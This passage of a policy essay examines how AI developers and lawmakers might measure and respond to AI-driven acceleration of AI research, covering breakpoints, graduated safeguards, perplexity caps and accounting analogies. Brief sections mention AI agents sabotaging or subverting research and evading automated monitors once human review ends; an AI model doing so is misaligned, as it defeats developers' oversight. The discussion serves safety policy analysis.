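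A second difficulty is that a company-wide threshold doesn't identify a particular release to hold back. When OpenAI found that its Astra model met the threshold for hacking, it knew which model needed stronger safeguards before release. But if research has doubled in speed because of six models, better tools and a year of practice, withholding the seventh model from customers would do little to slow it, because staff would keep using the first six and probably the seventh as well.

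But this is a limitation of release decisions, which were never a good way to slow research inside a company. The developer can restrict internal use directly, for instance by requiring a person to approve every large training run or by limiting the computing power available to research agents. The list of permissions that Chan and colleagues propose would show where AI can currently act alone. Anthropic describes compute as a potentially "critical lever" in any future effort to control the pace of AI development (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

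It could also become unclear who is responsible for a developer's total automation. A team that releases a model has to defend that model's safety, but no team is in charge of the total. Even if every model passes its own assessment, each team could reasonably blame the others for the combined result. The company can make one executive responsible for the total, with authority over internal use as well as releases. California law already imposes a related duty by requiring large frontier developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Responsibility for the industry's total is harder to assign, because no executive can limit what competitors do.

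The most serious objection is that developers control the data. A company may understate how much research it has automated to avoid regulation, or exaggerate it to attract investors. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether the company was right to leave it out of the report.

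Outsiders don't need a company's permission to estimate its number of researchers from sites such as LinkedIn, or its total computing from its spending, but neither estimate shows how much of the research AI does. To assess that, they need access to the company's records. METR's agreement for its November 2026 study let it disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on what was missing. This helps readers decide how far to trust the conclusions, even though they can't check them. More disclosure might not have settled whether the conclusions were right, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

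Anthropic now plans to host evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures like the automation index. Continuous access would improve on a review every few months because the evaluators could follow changes as they happened and choose what to examine. The arrangement's value will depend on whether the evaluators can publish unwelcome findings and whether Anthropic can end it at will.

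Governments could ask for some of the same information confidentially. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with how compute is divided, computing's share of research spending, AI's part in high-stakes decisions and attempts by AI to subvert research. Officials could then publish industry-wide totals without revealing any one company's plans to its competitors. Anthropic argues in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency is no longer enough and that governments need to play a larger role. Compute would be a sensible first test because Anthropic considers it one of the easiest inputs to verify, but the company dropped a planned check of its compute allocation from METR's study.

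## Events that might serve as natural breakpoints

A measure that covers a whole company still needs a threshold, and Anthropic's doubling is a number someone chose. A breakpoint is an event or level at which the process changes in kind, so a threshold there is not arbitrary. In a nuclear reactor, for example, physics sets the breakpoint at an average of one further split per splitting atom. The reaction dies away below that level and grows above it.

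A breakpoint must meet three conditions to be useful in a safety framework. The automation of AI research must change in kind at that point. People outside the company must be able to detect the change, because the company has a strong interest in whether the breakpoint is declared. The breakpoint must also come early enough to act on, which could mean a year or more before the serious danger if the safeguards include large security projects. None of the five most often suggested events clearly meets all three conditions.

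| Event | Does the process change in kind? | Could outsiders detect it? | Is it early enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI can replace an entry-level researcher | Only slightly | Only against a fixed job description | Yes |
| AI writes nearly all the code | No | Fairly easily | Yes, but it has almost happened already |
| Agents run research at scale without human review | Yes, in who checks the work | With access to the company's records | Yes, if the company decides deliberately |
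| AI can replace the whole research staff at competitive cost | Yes | Hardly, because the staff may stay | Probably not |
| AI progress sustains itself without more compute or people | Yes | Only through estimates from company data | Not if someone has to observe it first |

### Junior researchers and code

Until February 2026, Anthropic set its lower research threshold at AI that could replace an entry-level researcher. Reaching that point matters because a company that can run one artificial junior researcher can run thousands. But these researchers would still depend on senior people to choose the experiments and on a limited supply of chips, so research would speed up but still work in much the same way.

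The job also changes. A junior researcher hired in 2026 may spend the day directing agents that do what a junior researcher did in 2023. AI may already have replaced the job as described in 2023 but may never replace the current one, because the job consists of whatever AI cannot yet do. A developer that wanted to use this threshold would have to write down the duties as of a particular date and test whether AI can perform them.

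The share of code that AI writes is much easier to count, but nothing special happens as it approaches 100%. Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026. If coding once took half of a researcher's time, as Kwa assumed, making all of it instant would only double the researcher's output, and most of that gain would come before AI wrote the last few percent of the code. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic's report on its coding gains popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement" on social media. That may explain why people sometimes treat coding gains and recursive self-improvement as the same thing.

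### Agents working without human review

Once people stop reviewing what agents do, a company can no longer base its safety argument on a person noticing a bad experiment or an act of sabotage. It has to show instead that its automated monitors would notice, and that the AI systems doing the monitoring are trustworthy.

This could happen simply because there are too many agents to watch. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading lab's effective workforce will grow from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. If a lab had 3,000 staff and 300,000 agents, each person would have 100 agents to watch and could give each one less than five minutes in an eight-hour day spent doing nothing else.

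Unlike a gain in ability, the end of human review can be a decision made on a specific date. A company can require human approval for every large training run that agents start until its monitoring has passed certain tests, and an outside evaluator with access to the permissions and logs could check whether staff had complied. But review can also end gradually, without anyone deciding to end it. Each team may grant one more exception, as NASA's engineers did with the O-rings, or staff may approve hundreds of requests a day without reading them. A usable rule would therefore have to specify how much time or attention counts as review, and that number would be as arbitrary as any other threshold.

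### Replacing the whole research staff

Full replacement is the strongest candidate for a qualitative change among the events that concern AI capabilities. As long as one necessary task needs a person, that person limits the speed of everything else. Once no necessary task needs a person, research capacity can grow as fast as a company adds chips or makes its models cheaper to run.

Outsiders would have trouble seeing when AI becomes able to automate research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish this ability from actual automation, because a company may keep its researchers for legal reasons or because organisations change slowly. The timing also depends on the definition. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, ask when a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's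 best human researchers and no AI. A company could pass that point and still do better with both. Anthropic's own condition depends on cost, so it might be met earlier or later.

The main weakness of this line is that a developer that waited for full replacement would start preparing only after the danger had been growing for some time. Events have supported METR's objection that research could accelerate a great deal before full automation. None of the work that Anthropic measured in August was fully autonomous, yet by October the pace of its progress had roughly doubled. On the task-share curve, labour is already ten times as fast when one task in ten still needs a person. Anthropic partly concedes this weakness in its current policy, where it notes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

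Nobody knows how much warning there would be. In February 2026, one simple model in METR's research notes predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that AI would probably pass their version of the test in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Until then, even the most bullish of them had put the chance of AI passing before 2029 at only 50%. Their simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028, but several rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If a security project takes eighteen months, a developer that takes the 2027 forecast seriously should already have started.

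### When progress sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues argue that fully automating AI research isn't enough to guarantee an intelligence explosion, because good ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. They disagree with the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

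Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research in a month. But the next improvement will probably take more research than the last one. Which effect is larger depends on r, the number of times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Let the first doubling of cumulative effort take 12 months. The second requires twice as much research, because it has to equal everything done up to that point. If r is 2, the software is now four times as efficient, so twice the research takes half the time, or six months. If r is 1, the software is twice as efficient and the research takes another 12 months. If r is 0.5, the software is only 1.4 times as efficient and the research takes 17 months. (For simplicity, the pace here changes only at the end of each step.)

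| r | Software gain per doubling of effort | Months for each successive doubling of effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 |
| 1 | 2× | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.2 | 2.3× | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9, 6.9 |
| 2 | 4× | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 |

If r is below 1, software keeps improving but its growth rate falls. At 1, it improves at a steady percentage rate. Above 1, improvement speeds up even without more chips or people, and with r at 2 the infinite series would fit into 24 months. That is impossible in practice, so r must eventually fall. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others, which could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when the parts AI helps less with limit overall progress.

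The line at r = 1 is therefore a real breakpoint, much like the one in a reactor, but it doesn't determine how fast progress is on either side. At r = 1.2, the fifth doubling still takes more than half as long as the first, and a developer would hardly notice the acceleration from one doubling to the next.

### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025) examined how much past research effort had improved algorithms and concluded that the feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns once AI did the research. Later that year, Davidson and Houlden used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle, which includes both fading growth and very fast acceleration.

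Cunningham and colleagues show that, under steady growth, r can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Three of the estimates they collect put efficiency gains between threefold and tenfold a year, while a fourth puts them at 2.5-fold for frontier-scale training and 1.5-fold at small scale. Lab staff grew two- to threefold a year. If effort grows 2.5-fold a year, r is 1.2 with threefold efficiency gains (log 3 ÷ log 2.5) and 2.5 with tenfold gains. But research effort includes experiments as well as staff. If it has grown 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has, those values of r fall to 0.9 and 1.9. We can't tell from the published figures whether r is above or below 1.

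While people still do part of the research, r above 1 is not enough for growth to sustain itself. If a 10% gain in software raises total research effort by only 5%, r has to exceed 2. Allowing for this, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would currently have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents has been 9% per point. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point would multiply productivity by about 4 (1.15 to the tenth power), while a 9% gain would multiply it by about 2.4.

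By this estimate, AI progress was not yet sustaining itself in September 2026. The authors stress how uncertain the inputs are and see ample evidence that the 9% has been rising. Davidson's reading of METR's study points the same way.

The rest of the economy could also contribute to acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop, in which AI raises economic output and some of that output pays for more research. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning growth without limit in a finite time.

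### Are experiments the bottleneck?

The strongest reason to doubt that the acceleration would sustain itself is the limited supply of chips. AI can supply more researchers, but they need computing power to test their ideas. A company with ten times the labour and the same number of chips has a tenth as much computing power to test each idea. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

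Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and compute replaced each other easily, so extra AI researchers could keep progress going. But when they accounted for frontier models getting larger, and needing larger experiments to improve them, labour could hardly replace compute at all. With so little data, it's not surprising that the result depended so much on how they set up the model.

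According to METR's study, Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while growth in its training compute did not speed up. Davidson takes this as evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without extra compute, but not against the more moderate view that chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign that significant bottlenecks would arise in the next twelve months, though it wasn't confident.

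Time can be a bottleneck even when chips are plentiful. In an Epoch AI report cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Trammell argues that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research. If one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next, adding more agents doesn't shorten the wait.

Because of this dispute, nobody can confirm the crossing on the day it happens. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a criterion that an assessor could in principle apply. Each system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this must continue from system to system. Checking that takes several generations of models, by which time the acceleration would be well under way. A forecast could come sooner, but it needs figures that companies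 mostly keep private. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing goes to running AI researchers. Mowshowitz would like Congress to obtain METR's full report, and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra's default expectation, based on a reading of the METR study, is that better models will speed researchers up well beyond the current tenfold or so, which will bring the next models sooner. If the acceleration compounds this way, what Cotra calls the "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year.

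A simplified series (not Cotra's model) helps show why the dates are so close. Suppose the pace doubles each time models make what used to be a year's progress. Starting from twice the old pace, the first such gain takes six months, the second three months, the third six weeks, and all later gains together another six weeks, so the whole series takes a year. But in the year that METR studied, Anthropic's models made about two years' progress at the old pace, while the pace roughly doubled. If every doubling takes that much progress, the steps last 12, 6 and 3 months and so on, and the series takes two years.

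The extrapolation assumes that METR's central estimate is about right, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3, and that AI is the main cause. It also assumes that Cotra's square-root rule holds, because if compute matters more than labour, even very large gains in labour will add little. Finally, it assumes that the gains outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Cotra points out that because a developer's human workforce grows no faster than before, the developer needs more and more help from AI just to maintain the new pace of progress. Some of each model's contribution therefore goes to maintaining that pace.

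METR's results may also not generalize, because they measure progress on well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and coding, while broader abilities lag. Superintelligence in the usual sense would need both. Davidson thinks the evidence could still go either way, and is less convinced than Lifland and colleagues that an explosion is coming. But even a modest chance of a one- or two-year process is enough to rule out any threshold that takes a year to confirm.

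### Writing the line into law

A threshold that a company uses to prompt discussion can be vague, but one in a law that sends people to prison must be clear enough for them to recognise before they cross it. In November 2026, the day after METR published its estimate, US Representative Greg Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Casar then called for a "skinny bill" on the subject in the next Congress and suggested that Republicans might support it.

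People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) found that some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI into AI development, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or fully autonomous improvement. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) writes that the world is already in the early-to-middle stages of recursive self-improvement, whereas Anthropic uses "full recursive self-improvement" for systems that can build their own successors.

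Each meaning would produce a different ban. A ban on any feedback would have covered a researcher who asked a chatbot to fix some training code in 2023. A ban on fully autonomous improvement would not cover a company that kept one person to approve everything. A ban on self-sustaining acceleration would require a prosecutor to prove that r had passed 1, which economists can't do with the published data.

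Asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a broader bill that he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

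The bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it. It lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence and bans any system that has one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason objects that METR's doubling might or might not count as "greatly", but that "automate" has no such qualifier. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their account the bill would outlaw systems already in use. It would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which makes an unclear definition more dangerous for the people the bill covers.

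The sponsors might reply that they intend to stop today's frontier development, since the bill pauses it anyway. That answer works for the full bill but not for a skinny one, which appeals because it would leave most AI alone. The wording has the same fault as a threshold on the share of code that AI writes. It sets no level for "automate", so the word applies to a script that restarts crashed training jobs as well as to a system that designs its own successor.

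Removing human review would probably be the easiest of the five events to turn into an offence. A statute could, for example, make it illegal to start a training run above a certain size unless a named person had examined and approved the plan. An inspector could check the records, and a company would know in advance whether it was complying. But such a law would not stop AI from speeding up research under human supervision, and Casar was reacting to that speed.

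Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the US standards agency NIST track AI self-improvement. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A monitoring law can work with a rough definition instead of an exact line, because a company loses little by reporting something harmless. Monitoring could also give the government the figures on research spending and algorithmic progress needed to estimate r.

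## Safeguards that rise with measured automation

If no event makes a natural threshold, a developer can use graduated safeguards, which grow stronger as measured automation rises. They can strengthen in steps, using several thresholds that each have their own requirements, or continuously, using a formula with no threshold that raises the requirements a little whenever the measure rises.

One argument for graduated safeguards is that companies have less to lose by being honest about crossing a threshold. Under Anthropic's older policy, reaching a higher threshold meant very burdensome protections or even a pause. According to GovAI, Anthropic rewrote the policy partly because this gave it an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed.

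The table compares the two graduated designs with a single threshold, using the acceleration factor as the measure. All the numbers are illustrative, and no developer has adopted them. The single threshold is at a factor of 2, and the ladder has rungs at 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3. For a factor of a, the continuous rule requires:

- extra security spending of 10 × (a − 1)% of the research budget
- automated checks on 100 × (a − 1)% of AI agents' actions before they take effect, up to a maximum of 100%
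- 10 × (a − 1) full-time outside evaluators
- a public report every 6 ÷ a months, so that each report covers the same amount of progress

| Requirement | Design | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra security spending | Single threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Extra security spending | Ladder | 2% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Extra security spending | Continuous | 2% | 5% | 9% | 10% | 20% |
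| Agents' actions checked | Single threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Agents' actions checked | Ladder | 20% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents' actions checked | Continuous | 20% | 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Outside evaluators | Single threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Outside evaluators | Ladder | 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Outside evaluators | Continuous | 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 20 |
| Months between reports | Single threshold | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
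| Months between reports | Ladder | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Months between reports | Continuous | 5 | 4 | 3.2 | 3 | 2 |

The designs differ most at 1.9, which was METR's main estimate for Anthropic. Suppose a company has a research budget of $1 billion and can plausibly argue its factor down from 2 to 1.9. With a single threshold, it avoids $100 million of security spending and all ten evaluators. With the ladder, it saves $50 million, and with the continuous rule, only $10 million. The single threshold therefore makes $100 million depend on the difference between 1.9 and 2, which nobody can reliably detect.

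Under the continuous rule, a company still gains from a low estimate, because each 0.1 reduction in the measured factor saves it $10 million at any level. The rule doesn't make the measurement more precise either, and METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would translate into anywhere from 5 to 18 evaluators. All three designs therefore need someone independent to measure the factor.

### Graduated levels in current policies

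Anthropic has moved away from specifying safeguards that rise in steps. Its older policy specified protections for two levels beyond its models' current capabilities, while the version of February 2026 specified them only for the next level. The same rewrite merged the two research thresholds into one. Anthropic says it found lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid". But in the current policy, directly below the automated-research threshold, it notes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding versions of the same protections. Safeguards would then rise in steps, but Anthropic has not said where it would set the earlier thresholds.

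In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The remark concerned its earlier promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, which assumed that abilities in biology, hacking and research would all reach the next level together. Anthropic dropped that promise and decided to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the same update it split its research threshold in two, so it evidently still saw a use for several thresholds on one capability.

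Two other parts of Anthropic's policy come closer to graduated safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic turned a threshold for autonomous abilities into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards, but would not have to apply them at once. The current policy also recommends that developers argue that their AI systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. While the risk is only plausible, the argument can be simple and rely on what the models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers would probably have to add internal restrictions, monitoring and evidence about how the models tend to behave. The requirement increases continuously, but no formula sets it, so its strength depends on who judges the argument.

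Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It grades its own progress and tries not to weaken a goal just because it has missed it. The goals are not hard commitments, and the policy doesn't make them more demanding as the acceleration factor rises. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could promise a minimum level of staff or investment for these goals, or require the board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability. Either measure could easily be tightened in steps as measured automation rises.

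Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have two research levels, but neither pair covers the range in the table well. Google DeepMind puts no number on its acceleration level, and OpenAI's fivefold "Critical" level is beyond the last column. OpenAI's "High" level refers to a human assistant rather than a pace, so a developer would have to estimate how much such assistants speed up progress before placing it on the schedule.

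### OpenAI's proposal for successive limits

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a series of industry-wide limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would restrict how far AI may exceed human ability, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Under Anthropic's policy, crossing a threshold creates a need for safeguards. Altman and Brockman would require the safeguards first, so that a delay in safeguards would delay development instead of leaving a dangerous system without protection.

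They suggest using perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and pretraining loss is its logarithm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had made the case for the measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki argued that most techniques in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of text, and published OpenAI's figures so that developers could begin to agree on shared standards.

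*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes its present effect, though a developer that accepted the principle would find it harder to argue later that safeguards can wait.

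Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the data but had three objections to using pretraining loss as a limit. One was that the measure leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capabilities index.

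According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, Kaplan also objected that developers could shift the number by changing how they set up the training or format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A company could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and its perplexity would be infinite because it would give any text containing a Z zero probability. A subtler trick could work too. Suppose a model with a perplexity of 10 gives the correct word a probability of 10⁻³⁰, instead of 0.1, once in every hundred words. Its perplexity rises to 19.5, although it predicts the other 99 words as well as before. The model would then look much weaker than it is. Auditors would have to inspect the training data and algorithms to catch this, and some cases would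 be unclear even to them.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on loss would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Early evidence suggests they would gain a lot from it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds that, among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about half as fast as at the frontier of such models. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a company with an acceleration factor of 2 would still progress at about its old pace under a cap (2 × 0.52 = 1.04). Ivanov doubts that the result transfers neatly, especially once a cap has left post-training and extra computing at the time of use as the only ways to improve.

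A cap can also let progress build up for later. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and a developer spends six months at the limit, its methods will be about 2.4 times as efficient (the square root of 6) when the limit loosens. Its next model could then be an unusually large step, which the ladder is meant to prevent. Larsen and colleagues note that nearly every way of slowing AI has this problem, and they would prefer a version that also restricts work on better algorithms. They still support the proposal with a reasonable third party as judge, because gaining time now is valuable even if developers later make up some of the delayed progress.

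I find Kaplan's argument against using perplexity as the only measure convincing, but it isn't a reason to reject successive limits. Kaplan wants developers to combine several measures, including models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last matters most for research automation. Perplexity describes one model before post-training, so it would not reflect better tools, more agents or staff who have learned to delegate.

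### Which safeguards can rise smoothly

A continuous rule suits safeguards that a company can increase in small steps, such as checking more of its agents' actions, admitting another evaluator, publishing a report two weeks sooner or waiting longer before using a new model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had recommended 60 to 90 days and may lengthen the wait over time. A developer could tie such a wait to its acceleration factor, for example by waiting 14 days at a factor of 1.5 and 60 days at a factor of 2.

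A short wait may achieve very little, however. Häggström (2026) calls Anthropic's 14-day wait inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add twelve weeks in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add twelve to eighteen months.

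Security against skilled attackers improves in much larger steps. A company can't keep out a foreign intelligence service by completing 90% of its defences, because the attackers will look for the missing 10%. The security row of the table rises smoothly only because it measures spending, and a developer could spend 9% of its budget on security and still have weights that a state could steal. Some protection can't yet be bought with any amount of money. GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, considers the highest of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND currently impossible to achieve.

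Continuous rules are also harder to enforce. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They argue that the definition of this work has to hold up when companies relabel their activities to avoid it, and be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on most cases. The same tests are useful here. Suppose a company puts its factor at 1.6 and an outside assessor puts it at 1.8. The continuous rule would require six evaluators by the first estimate and eight by the second, so the two would have to settle their disagreement before anyone knew whether the company was complying. The ladder would require five by either estimate, and assessors would need to agree on the exact value only near a rung.

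A definite duty is also easier to check. An inspector can find out whether a company isolated its weights by a certain date, but would struggle to show that its monitoring was 10% weaker than it should have been. The most workable policy would probably combine the two designs, using a formula for reports, checks and waiting periods, and rungs for large projects and for what agents may do without approval. The top rung could be a breakpoint such as full replacement of the research staff, as long as its protections were ready well before then.

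### When the work has to start

Suppose a developer wants a secure computing facility in place when its acceleration factor reaches 2, and the facility takes nine months to build. If the factor is rising by 0.05 a month, it will rise by 0.45 during construction, so work has to start by the time it reaches 1.55. In general, work on a safeguard has to start when the factor reaches the level at which the safeguard is needed, minus the expected rise during construction.

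| Time to build | Start at, if the factor rises 0.05 a month | Start at, if it rises 0.1 a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.85 | 1.7 |
| 9 months | 1.55 | 1.1 |
| 18 months | 1.1 | Before any acceleration |

These starting levels assume that the developer knows its current factor. If its latest measurement is three months old, the nine-month project in the middle column has to start when that measurement is 1.4, because the true factor will already be 1.55. If the factor instead compounds at 8% a month, it would double in nine months, so the developer would have to start the project at a factor of 1, before it could see any acceleration.

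Each rung of a ladder should therefore list both the safeguards a developer must have finished and the projects it must have begun. On the illustrative ladder, the developer could begin the facility at 1.5 and finish it by 2. Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint followed this principle.

Forecasts will sometimes be wrong, and a developer whose factor stalls at 1.7 would have built an expensive facility before it needed one. It can reduce the waste by starting with design and hiring, which cost much less than construction, and stopping there if the acceleration fades. Starting late is harder to correct. If a developer waits until its factor reaches 2 to begin the nine-month project, and the factor keeps rising by 0.05 a month, it will be at 2.45 when the project finishes.

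A developer could also slow down until its safeguards catch up, as Amodei (2026) urged the industry to do in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the table, halving the monthly rise moves the starting point for a nine-month project from 1.1 to 1.55, which a developer is much more likely to notice in time. In November 2026, after declaring its threshold met, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Six weeks is enough to fix many existing weaknesses, but a nine-month project begun at the start of the delay would still have about seven and a half months left when the delay ended.

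## Rules in other fields that add up small changes

Regulators in other fields have dealt for decades with series of changes that each look too small to report. US rules for company accounts, nuclear plants and medical devices differ mainly in what they compare the latest change with and in whether anyone tracks the total.

### A $20 error that grows to $100

A company doesn't have to correct an accounting error that is immaterial, which roughly means too small to affect the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission regulates US public companies. Its *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) explains how to measure an error that builds up over time. In the bulletin's example, a company overstates what it owes by another $20 each year for five years.

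The "rollover" method counts only the $20 error that arose in the current year's income statement. The "iron curtain" method counts the whole $100 error on the year-end balance sheet. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, companies could previously use either one. Some that relied on the rollover method let an error grow until removing it would have seriously distorted that year's income. They then argued that the error should stay on the balance sheet forever.

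The iron curtain method has a different weakness. If the company removes the whole $100 in year five, its balance sheet is correct, but its expenses for that year are $80 too low because $80 of the correction belongs to earlier years. The method doesn't count this as an error. The SEC's staff therefore told companies to measure errors both ways and adjust their accounts if either result is material.

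Suppose $50 is material for this company. The rollover figure stays at $20, but the iron curtain figure reaches $60 in year three. Correcting the error then would distort that year's expenses by $40, which is still immaterial. If the company waits until year five, the distortion is $80, and it has to correct its earlier accounts as well, even though the error in each of those years was immaterial.

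An AI developer could copy this by measuring the speed-up over both the previous model and a fixed baseline, and acting if either is large. The fixed baseline would catch ten releases that each add 8%, and the comparison with the previous model would catch sudden jumps back to a level reached before. For example, a developer's acceleration factor might fall from 1.6 to 1.1 during a chip shortage and then return to 1.6 in a single quarter. The speed-up over the baseline would be no higher than before the shortage, but the safety team would have to cope with a 45% jump in the pace of research.

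The bulletin also made it easier for companies to switch. A company that had properly followed its old method could enter the accumulated error in its opening balances instead of restating earlier years, as long as it disclosed how and when each part arose and that it had considered the errors immaterial. A developer could similarly introduce a cumulative assessment by publishing the total change since the baseline and the dates of its main parts. Without that option, it might avoid the new test for fear of discrediting its earlier verdicts.

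Measuring errors both ways did not settle how large an error has to be to count as material. More than two years later, Compliance Week reported that companies still had many questions, and a partner at the accounting firm PwC said most were about materiality. Accountants at least know what they are adding up, because an old error remains on the balance sheet in dollars, where an auditor can find it. No AI developer has a comparable account that still shows how much its research accelerated last year.

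### A nuclear plant compared with its current self

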